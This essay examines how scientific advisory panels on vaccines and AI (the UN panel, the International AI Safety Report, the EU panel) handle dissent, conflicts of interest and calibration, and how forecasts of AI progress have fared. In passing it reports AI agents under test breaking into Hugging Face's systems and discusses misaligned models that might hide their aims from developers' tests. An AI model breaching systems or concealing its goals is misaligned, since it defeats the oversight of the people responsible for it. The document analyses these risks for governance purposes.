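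Nutt's committee, which became Drug Science, no longer depended on the home secretary but still needed money. It has since taken grants from companies that sell medical cannabis, and says they have no influence over its work. Unofficial advisers with such funding should face the same questions about conflicts of interest that official advisers would.

### Rival vaccine advice in the United States

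A "shadow" advisory body is one without official status, whatever the quality of its science. Some shadow advisers of 2020 later became official ones. Martin Kulldorff, who co-wrote that year's Great Barrington Declaration against lockdowns, chaired the new ACIP for its first six months in 2025. The medical establishment, which had defended federal advice against him, then had to offer its own advice from outside government.

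The new system separates assessing the evidence from making recommendations. The University of Minnesota started the Vaccine Integrity Project in April 2025 with money from a foundation set up by the Walmart heiress Christy Walton. The project's staff collect and assess the research, and medical societies then decide what to recommend to their own patients. Its *2026-27 Respiratory Season Evidence Review*, conducted with the American Medical Association, found that vaccines and other immunisations against flu, Covid-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) still protect against severe illness and death, and that comparative studies had raised no new safety concerns. Several societies published recommendations for the winter on 2 September 2026 (Landi, 2026, *Leading medical groups release flu, COVID vaccine recommendations as CDC guidance lags*).

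Societies of paediatricians, family doctors and obstetricians have relied heavily on the same review when recommending a vaccine, so their recommendations are less independent than they appear. An error in that review could mislead all of them. A second team that repeated part of the search and assessment would add more than another society's endorsement.

In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to issue joint vaccine recommendations, and states in the north-east set up a similar body. All four western states had Democratic governors, so people could have guessed that they would reject Kennedy's changes. The American Academy of Pediatrics is harder to dismiss as partisan, because it has published vaccine advice since the 1930s and its childhood schedule is largely the same as before the dispute.

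Kennedy accuses the academy of serving the vaccine makers that donate to it. The academy says donors have no influence on its recommendations. It is also suing him over ACIP, so it has a stake in showing that his committee was wrong. The donations and the lawsuit are not evidence about whether a vaccine works, but they are reasons for the academy to publish its members' ties and any dissent, as a good official committee would.

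Part of the disagreement is over the threshold for recommending a vaccine. In August 2025 the academy recommended Covid-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months, while Britain offered it to hardly any healthy children. British advisers had access to the same research, but they weigh cost and require a larger benefit before recommending a vaccine to everyone. The different recommendations therefore do not show that either side misjudged how well the vaccine works.

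Vaccine advisers could test their calibration more easily than most bodies in this field. Researchers measure the flu vaccine's effectiveness each winter, and in the United States it has ranged from 19% to 60% since 2009. The Vaccine Integrity Project, or any future ACIP, could publish an 80% range every autumn for how much each vaccine will reduce hospital admissions in each age group. With three diseases and several age groups, they would have dozens of results within a few years, although a badly matched flu strain would make several forecasts wrong at once.

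### What doctors and insurers follow

The FDA's own vaccine committee still functions, and in May 2026 it chose the variant that this winter's Covid-19 vaccines should target. ACIP would normally then have advised on who should get them (McCrear and Goad, 2026, *Who Recommends COVID-19 Vaccines Without ACIP?*), but a court had blocked the appointments of most of its members in March. No federal law stops doctors from following their professional society's advice instead.

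Pharmacists and insurers have less freedom because many laws refer to ACIP by name. In late August 2025, the pharmacy chain CVS required a prescription for the new Covid-19 vaccine, or did not offer it, in more than a dozen states, mostly because state law let pharmacists give only vaccines that ACIP had recommended. Many states have since changed such laws to accept advice from medical societies or their own health departments. Federal law requires insurers to cover vaccines that ACIP recommends, but not those that only a medical society recommends. In September 2025, the insurers' trade association promised that its members would keep covering every vaccine on the earlier federal list until the end of 2026.

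State laws cannot fill the whole gap, because most Americans with insurance through work belong to plans that their employer funds directly, which states cannot regulate in this way. Employers have therefore asked for a return to a single federal process. *RFI* (Branson, 2026), a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce to the health department, urges the department to keep ACIP's established methods for grading evidence. It warns that changes made outside those methods confuse doctors, patients and employers about what is recommended and covered. An unofficial body can match the official one's science, but its advice does not have the same legal force, so patients whose insurance coverage depends on official recommendations may have to pay for a vaccine that their own doctor recommends.

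## How the present AI panels are built

Three official bodies now assess the evidence on AI for governments. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to report every year on AI's non-military opportunities, risks and impacts. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. The European Union's scientific panel of independent experts advises the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, under the EU's AI Act.

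| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Open call; the secretary-general proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them for three years | The UK government chose the chair, who chooses the writers; about 30 governments nominate an advisory panel | Open call; the Commission selects up to 60 people for two years, renewable |
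| Funding and secretariat | UN staff, plus gifts from three governments and a private fund | UK government, through its AI Security Institute | Commission staff and the EU budget |
| Conflicts of interest | Members disclose interests, but the July 2026 report does not list them | Company staff comment on drafts but do not decide the text | Members must be independent of AI providers; the law makes their declarations public |
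| Confidence language | No defined scale | No defined scale | "Reason to suspect" a risk is enough for an alert; no probability |
| Review | The July 2026 report describes no outside review | Government nominees, academics, companies and campaign groups comment on drafts | The AI Office can investigate after an alert |
| Dissent | A report can state members' disagreement; the first one has none | One named objection, in 2024 | Members vote, and silence can count as consent |

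### How the UN chose its panel

The UN recruited far more openly than SAGE did. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered a public call in autumn 2025. The secretary-general proposed 40 people, looking for expertise and a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They come from 37 countries, with no more than two from any one country. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against the list. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

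Computer scientists from 20 countries may still make the same mistakes if they read the same papers. The panel's mix of professions probably improves its accuracy more than its mix of nationalities does, because it also includes economists, doctors, lawyers, a philosopher and a journalist, who start from different evidence. One weakness is that all 40 members began three-year terms together, so whoever is secretary-general in 2029 could propose an entirely new list, which staggered terms would prevent.

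General Assembly resolution 79/325, which set up the panel, fixes its size and main tasks but not how it should make decisions. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its members, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. At the IPCC, a meeting of all the member governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. At the UN panel, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs are responsible for these rules. In March the panel's members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

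During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a design closer to the IPCC's, with a council of 40 governments, a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts and four working groups. A council could have settled the rules before the scientists started work, but it would also have given governments a place to press for the findings they wanted. The panel's freedom to write its own rules is valuable provided that it writes them early, because members will find it easier to agree on a fair rule about dissent before they know who will dissent.

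### Who runs the panel's secretariat

Critics of the UN panel disagree about where its secretariat sits. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) places the secretariat inside the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and calls for a firewall between them because the office has its own policy mandate. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give that office the secretariat and wanted to draw on the UN's many agencies with AI expertise.

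UN documents suggest that Oweke describes what governments wanted, and that Tucker and colleagues describe, with some simplification, what governments got. The head of the office, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists 21 staff. Nine, including Gill, work for his office and handle all the coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Another nine, who served as rapporteurs, come from five other parts of the UN, including UNESCO. The remaining three, who helped with editing and drafting, come from the United Nations University. These three answer to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters, but must also share their work with the secretariat.

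The office therefore runs the secretariat but does not employ the people who help write the reports. This is a protection, but it does not cover everyone who helps. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, says that several people from its community contributed to the report, while the staff list covers only UN personnel. When a British delegate asked in June how members and non-members had shared the drafting, Ressa said it was collective.

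The panel's funding is a weaker point. Its donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which belongs to the philanthropic group of eBay's founder. The secretariat says the panel could not have done its job without them. Tucker and colleagues object that the report gives no amounts or conditions. They want governments to pay into a common pool so that nobody can link one country's money to one report, though they say the missing details are not evidence that donors have captured the panel. A pool would also make it harder to cut off the panel's funding. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings, and a donor who disliked a report could refuse.

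### What "broad consensus" means

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Members chose among seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety, and could attend any other group's meetings. They met more than 60 times online and once in person, for three days in Madrid. Ressa said at the launch that members had written the report in about a month and a half.

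The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. The report says it represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member has to endorse every point. At the launch, however, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on". Two weeks earlier, Bengio had said that seeking consensus sometimes meant keeping to points that "a sufficient majority" accepted, according to the transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

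These descriptions imply very different levels of agreement. Suppose each of the 40 members accepts 95% of the findings, and their objections are independent. The probability that all 40 accept any particular finding is then

0.95⁴⁰ = 0.13

so 87% of the findings have at least one objector, and the average finding has two. Every member could still honestly say that she broadly agreed with the report. The same disclaimer would also fit a report in which 15 members rejected one crucial finding, and a reader would have no way of knowing which finding it was.

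In Madrid, the members agreed on a procedure for dissent. Bengio told the General Assembly that each member would read the finished text and decide whether to sign off on it, and that the report would state any disagreement at the end. No member could veto the majority view, and none dissented.

Removing the veto was wise, since a single government can hold up a sentence in the IPCC's summary for days. But members signed off after months of weekly meetings, just before a deadline, and could only choose "go" or "no-go" on the whole report. A member who thought one finding overconfident might well have decided that it wasn't worth a public "no", so the lack of dissent on the UN panel is only weak evidence that its members agreed. Dissent is easier on the American committee on reactor safety, whose members can object to a single conclusion.

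Ressa also told governments that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists who have to agree will converge on a middle position. Brysse and colleagues suspected the same tendency in climate assessments. Governments preparing for bad outcomes also need some idea of how bad those outcomes could be, as they did with the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range. The UN panel could ask each member privately for a probability and publish the spread.

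The report has no scale for confidence. It says, for instance, that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One minister could read that as a 1% chance and another as 40%. The report is more helpful about what scientists do not know. It lists areas, such as the labour market, where the evidence is too limited for confident conclusions.

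The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, has a similar problem. It concerns an incident last summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), a notice about the brief, says that stopping the incident "is no assurance" that people can reliably control AI agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, and it separates what happened from what might happen later. This is careful, but "no assurance" is compatible with almost any probability. The notice also says that the traditional way of safeguarding AI "is unravelling", which sounds much more certain.

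The notice repeats that the UN does not review or approve the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. This answers one doubt that Tucker and colleagues raised in July, whether governments would filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summary. The notice does not announce any rules of procedure, confidence scale or published declarations of interest. The panel would need to adopt these by May 2027 to have them in place for its next annual report, which it plans to deliver in time for a meeting of governments in New York.

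### Members' ties to AI companies and their funders

Members of the UN panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, and Ressa said they must keep these disclosures up to date. They have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. But readers of the July report cannot see the disclosures, and the report describes no rule for when a member should step aside. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while at the IPCC a committee reviews declarations confidentially. They recommend the European model, along with a standing committee on conflicts and rules on recusal.

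Oweke counts four members who work mainly for big American technology companies. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* names two people with such jobs, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. If the panel voted, and these four leaned towards their employers by the 11 percentage points that Pham-Kanter found among some FDA advisers, they would shift the overall vote by about one percentage point. But the panel drafts in groups of about six people, and members choose their own groups. Two company employees would make up a third of a group, and the others might defer to them on how the most advanced systems work. Asking company employees to step aside from passages about their employers would solve most of this problem while keeping their expertise.

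Some ties are subtler and run through donors. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose technology it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Such a tie can arise through research funding. According to public records, LawZero, a non-profit research group that Bengio co-leads, started in 2025 with money from several donors, including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It is hard to say which way this would bias anyone, because an investor in Anthropic gains if the company does well, but the same donors have spent heavily on research into the dangers of AI. Readers can weigh the tie only if they know about it,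 and they are likely to think worse of it if they learn about it from a newspaper instead of the panel.

The critics have interests too. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the website that published her group's article has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear beside the article, which asks the panel for roughly the same kind of disclosure.

### The International AI Safety Report and its chair

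Responsibility is clearest in the *International AI Safety Report*, because its chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say over the content. He chooses the writers, who come mostly from universities and research institutes. Nearly a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025. About 30 governments, together with the EU, the UN and the OECD, each nominate someone to an advisory panel that comments on drafts but cannot block them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, provides the secretariat.

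This arrangement lets the chair respond quickly. The authors finished writing the 2025 edition in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than its predecessors on several hard reasoning tests. Bengio added a note under his own name, saying that progress might stay fast or accelerate. Readers could see that this was the chair's judgement, which the nearly one hundred contributors had not had time to debate.

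The drawback is that so much depends on the chair. Bengio had warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI before the UK government chose him. A reader who knows this will learn less from a report that stresses those dangers than if the chair had begun as a sceptic. The nominees and outside reviewers can correct errors of fact but have less influence over emphasis.

The editions have shown disagreement in different ways. The interim edition of May 2024 included a named objection from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the advisory panel. He thought the report's tone was too negative and might leave policymakers feeling that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. Printing his view was good practice, although colleagues can't easily use evidence to answer an objection to tone.

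The January 2025 edition described disputes in the text. On whether people might lose control of advanced AI, it reported that some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be severe. This is much more informative than a compromise, because it shows ministers that the experts are far apart. But readers can't tell whether "some" means three people or fifty. The secretariat could ask every contributor for an anonymous probability estimate and publish the results in a chart.

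The US government supported the first full edition but declined to back the second, published in February 2026. Unless a government says which findings it disputes, readers learn more from its refusal about its policy than about the evidence.

The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* are less independent of each other than their separate sponsors suggest. Bengio leads or co-leads both, and Ressa told the General Assembly that the UN panel had relied on the safety report's synthesis of the evidence. If both warn of the same danger, a minister should not count them as two independent warnings. At the June briefing, the British delegate asked how the UN panel would avoid duplicating the safety report. Some duplication would help calibration if a second team assessed the original studies for itself.

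### The EU panel and its power to raise the alarm

The EU's panel has the strictest rules on independence. The European Commission's (2025) implementing rules cap the panel at 60 experts, who should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. That would rule out a serving employee of Google DeepMind. The AI Act also requires each expert to declare their interests publicly. It is less clear that the rules would exclude a scientist whose research depends on money from a foundation or investor with a stake in an AI company.

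The panel advises on which models pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, and on how to test them. The European Commission's call for candidates also lists support for national regulators who ask for it. The panel's most unusual power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give facts and reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the company or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company on its behalf.

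"Reason to suspect" is a low threshold, as it should be for this kind of alarm. If missing a dangerous model does 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary investigation, the panel should send an alert once the probability of danger passes 1%. At that threshold, most alerts would be false, even if the members were perfectly calibrated. Each alert should therefore state a probability, so that the AI Office knows which to investigate first and nobody takes a false alarm as proof of bad judgement.

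Alerts could also give the panel a set of specific claims that investigators soon check, which the other two bodies lack. If the probabilities in past alerts proved well calibrated, the AI Office would know how far to trust the next one. But Article 90 of the AI Act, which creates the alerts, does not require anyone to publish them, so outsiders may never learn how often the panel has used this power. The public record so far is mostly about how the Commission set the panel up. Publishing the probability and the result after each case closes would be enough for outsiders to judge the panel's calibration.

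The panel has less control over its own procedure than the UN's panel does. Under the European Commission's *Rules of procedure* (2025), it adopts its rules by simple majority, but only if the secretariat proposes them and agrees to them. The Commission provides the secretariat, so the sponsor can veto the rules its advisers work under. The rules must also cover voting "through silence procedure", in which a text passes unless someone objects by a deadline. This is efficient for routine business, but for a judgement about risk it has the same fault as the CDC director's telephone calls in 1976, because silence doesn't show how sure a member is.

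### The case for the present designs

Speed is the best argument for a light procedure. Oweke notes that the IPCC takes six to seven years over each cycle of reports, and that its counterpart for biodiversity takes about three. The UN panel's report cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double 10 to 18 times in six years, and a report on the IPCC's schedule would describe systems no longer in use. The UN panel took less than five months from its appointment to its first report, and published its brief on the Hugging Face incident within the same season.

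It saved some of that time by skipping the rounds of outside review that the IPCC uses, and the September brief came out as an "advance unedited version". Oweke observes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Less scrutiny is acceptable for an urgent warning if the panel labels it clearly and corrects it later. It is harder to defend for the annual report, where even two weeks of outside comments might catch serious mistakes. Bengio said in June that the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts.

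Both the UN panel and the safety report also avoid the line-by-line negotiation that has removed so much content from the IPCC's summaries. At the launch in July, Bengio said that facts and preferences are different kinds of thing and that mixing them distorts the truth. People who had seen the negotiation over the IPCC's summary had advised the panel to keep the two apart. The panel therefore leaves recommendations to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments that the same resolution created.

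In June, China asked for practical and actionable recommendations, while India and Switzerland insisted that the panel should stay out of policy. The panel can be useful without recommending anything, for example by setting out what would probably happen if governments acted too early or too late on a given risk. No government has approved the panel's findings, which gives the panel more freedom but also makes the findings easier for any government to ignore than a summary its own delegates have signed.

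The third defence is that few people understand the most advanced AI systems, and many of those people work for the companies that build the systems. A panel that excluded all of them might misjudge what the systems can do. With more than 2,600 applicants, the UN could surely have filled four seats with other qualified people, but perhaps not with people who had inside knowledge of such systems. The EU's panel could get much of the same knowledge by hearing company scientists as witnesses.

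These arguments justify doing without government approval and long reviews, but not withholding declarations of interest or omitting how many members support each main finding. Publishing both would take only days and would not give any government a say over the text. Another of Tucker and colleagues' proposals, that the panel publish records of its deliberations, would be harder to defend, because the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that the panel's members would then argue less freely.

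### Advisory groups inside AI companies

AI companies also appoint outside experts as advisers, but usually publish little beyond the experts' names and the subjects they will discuss. In October 2025 OpenAI announced a council of eight experts on well-being and AI, and said that it remained responsible for its own decisions. These companies choose their advisers, set the questions and can dissolve the groups, so the groups have fewer protections than most government committees.

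These groups can be fragile. In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise on the ethics of AI and other technologies. Thousands of employees objected to one member, who led a conservative think tank, and Google cancelled the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

The clearest public record of a company overruling its advisers comes from Axon, which makes Tasers and police software. In 2022 its AI ethics board voted eight to four against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a mass shooting at a Texas school, the company announced it would develop the drones anyway. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Most company advisers give their advice in private, and outsiders learned how this board voted only because its members went public.

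## What makes calibrated advice on AI safety hard

Advice on AI safety could be badly calibrated even if the panel giving it chose its members fairly, polled them in private and published every dissent. The panel's figures may be out of date before a minister reads them. AI companies hold much of the evidence, and experts have often misjudged how fast AI would improve. The harms that governments fear most have never happened, so nobody has a record of predicting them.

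### Findings that go out of date within months

In July the UN panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The best-known estimates come from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, below the panel's range. At that rate time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold if they doubled every seven months.

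The newest figures are also the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the test contained few tasks long enough to show where the model would fail.

The pace of AI progress strains outside review the most. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 9% during a two-week comment period and more than triple during a six-month one. An annual report can accommodate the shorter period but not the longer one. The *International AI Safety Report* judged that the field was moving too fast for one publication a year, so it added two short updates between its yearly editions, in October and November 2025. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident came out faster still, but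 without outside review.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants did not agree on how often a body should revise its risk estimates, but most thought new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should prompt a revision. They also suggested keeping a list of the assumptions behind each estimate, so that staff can see which estimates a new model has undermined.

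However, a panel that publishes mainly after alarming incidents gives its readers mostly alarming news, and nobody can fairly score the calibration of advisers who choose when to forecast. The panel therefore still needs to answer the same questions on a fixed date each year, whatever has happened. Between those dates, it can use briefs to withdraw or change particular answers.

### Evidence that the developers control

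In August Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on the risks from the models it had on 15 July. METR reviewed two parts of the report and had very different access for each.

The first part was about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they thought it was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they had only said that they agreed with Anthropic, readers would not have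 learned why they thought the risk was low, and if it is low only because the models are weak, it will rise as they improve.

METR had much more evidence for the second part, on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

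METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. One index of test scores gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, while other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It was right to look beyond the statistical interval because the method itself was in doubt, as the IPCC did for sea level in 2013. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but called that guess substantially uncertain.

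Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR was at least free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is behind most of the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted version.

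Outsiders fill such gaps with their own models. Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made the search for better algorithms two to three times as fast, because some progress comes from extra computing power instead. That search takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally, so she squares the speedup, which implies that AI has multiplied researchers' work by four to nine. If their work counted for 70% instead of half, the same reasoning would give only about three to five. Cotra is open about how uncertain this is, but with the redacted data on bottlenecks she might have been able to tell which assumption was better.

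The gap between private and public evidence also affected the wording. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In August the company publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

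If a regulator treats METR's later estimate of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) as a probability distribution, the chance that the true figure is above two is about 40%. A best estimate just under two is compatible with both "not yet" and "40% likely already", but a regulator would prepare very differently for them. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

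A developer can also sound surer than its evidence allows by treating overlapping arguments as independent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed in a model is "very unlikely". It gives four lines of evidence, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that each line, taken alone, would lower the probability from 50% to 20% for "unlikely" or 35% for "somewhat unlikely". If the four lines are independent, together they lower it to about 2%. If they all depend on one assumption, such as that Anthropic's tests would catch a model that hides its aims, the probability may be no lower than 20%. An outside panel with access to the full report would help most by estimating how far such arguments overlap.

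Reviewers who depend on a developer for access are in a weak position. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to its models. It disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had checked that person's work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. A government has the same kind of control over a committee when it narrows the committee's questions.

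Even reviewers with access can fall behind the pace of AI development. METR published its last review of the August report on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the report describes. By METR's own estimate, time horizons had doubled in that time. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research and warned that calibrated answers to surveys are hard to get.

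An official panel could do better if it had a legal right to information, as the EU's panel does indirectly through the Commission. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the broad findings and trusted technical bodies see the details. The public could learn more from this arrangement if the reviewers published two probabilities, one written down before they saw any secret evidence and one afterwards. If they moved from 30% to 60%, readers would know that the hidden evidence was about 3.5 times as likely to appear if the claim was true as if it was false, without learning what the evidence was. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI developers, and a company might still object that the direction of the change reveals something.

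### How well experts have predicted AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. In 2025 the institute scored the questions whose answers had become known. On four questions about AI, it compared the results with the probabilities that each group had given them:

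| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9% | 21% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20% | 44% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2% | 9% |

The superforecasters and the AI experts both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The typical superforecaster expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the typical AI expert in 2030, but two companies' models achieved it in July 2025. Although four results are too few to measure calibration, especially since the same advances in language models produced them all, the errors were large and all in the same direction.

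Experts have also overestimated AI. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted that AI tools would cut the time per task by nearly 40%, but the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is a poor guide to what AI can do now. It is still a good reason not to correct experts' forecasts by simply assuming that everything will happen sooner. Experts had underestimated how well AI would do in tests but overestimated how much it would help at work, and governments mostly need advice about its effects at work.

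The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the expert's knowledge does. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. When asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave a combined forecast of even odds by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave even odds by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

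The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, comes closest to a standing body with a record. It surveys more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and company staff, with new questions every month for three years. In an early round, they gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance on average. Many of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, so no one can score those answers for years.

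Several forecasters changed their minds this November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

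These revisions suggest that the earlier forecasts were too slow, but they are weaker evidence of that than outcomes would be. The revisions are also not independent. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, and METR's assessment changed many other people's minds too. If several forecasters revise their forecasts in the same direction after reading the same partly redacted report, a minister should treat their agreement as little more than one piece of evidence.

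Cotra's own forecast shows the danger of judging forecasts too soon. In January, when the best model's time horizon was about five hours, her central estimate for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. In March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she wrote that she had been much too conservative. But in November METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The comparison is rough because METR had moved to a new, harder set of tasks, but her January forecast may turn out to have been quite good.

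Performance weights like those in Cooke's model would be risky with such a record, because the people who best forecast AI's test scores may be the worst at forecasting its effects at work. But experts' accuracy is easier to check in AI than in climate science, because test results, product releases and security incidents arrive every month. A panel that started forecasting them now could learn something about its own errors within a year.

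### Harms that have never happened

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed this eightfold gap.

Scoring the forecasts will not settle whether the superforecasters or the experts were right. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to compare them. If humanity survives until 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.62% chance and the experts 97%. Those probabilities differ by a factor of only 1.03, so a reader who began with no preference between the groups should end up 51% sure that the superforecasters were right.

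Evidence accumulates slowly even for smaller disasters. Suppose one panel puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a thousand people at 2% and another puts it at 0.2%. Ten years without such an attack would raise the odds in favour of the second panel from even to only (0.998/0.98)¹⁰, or about 1.2 to 1.

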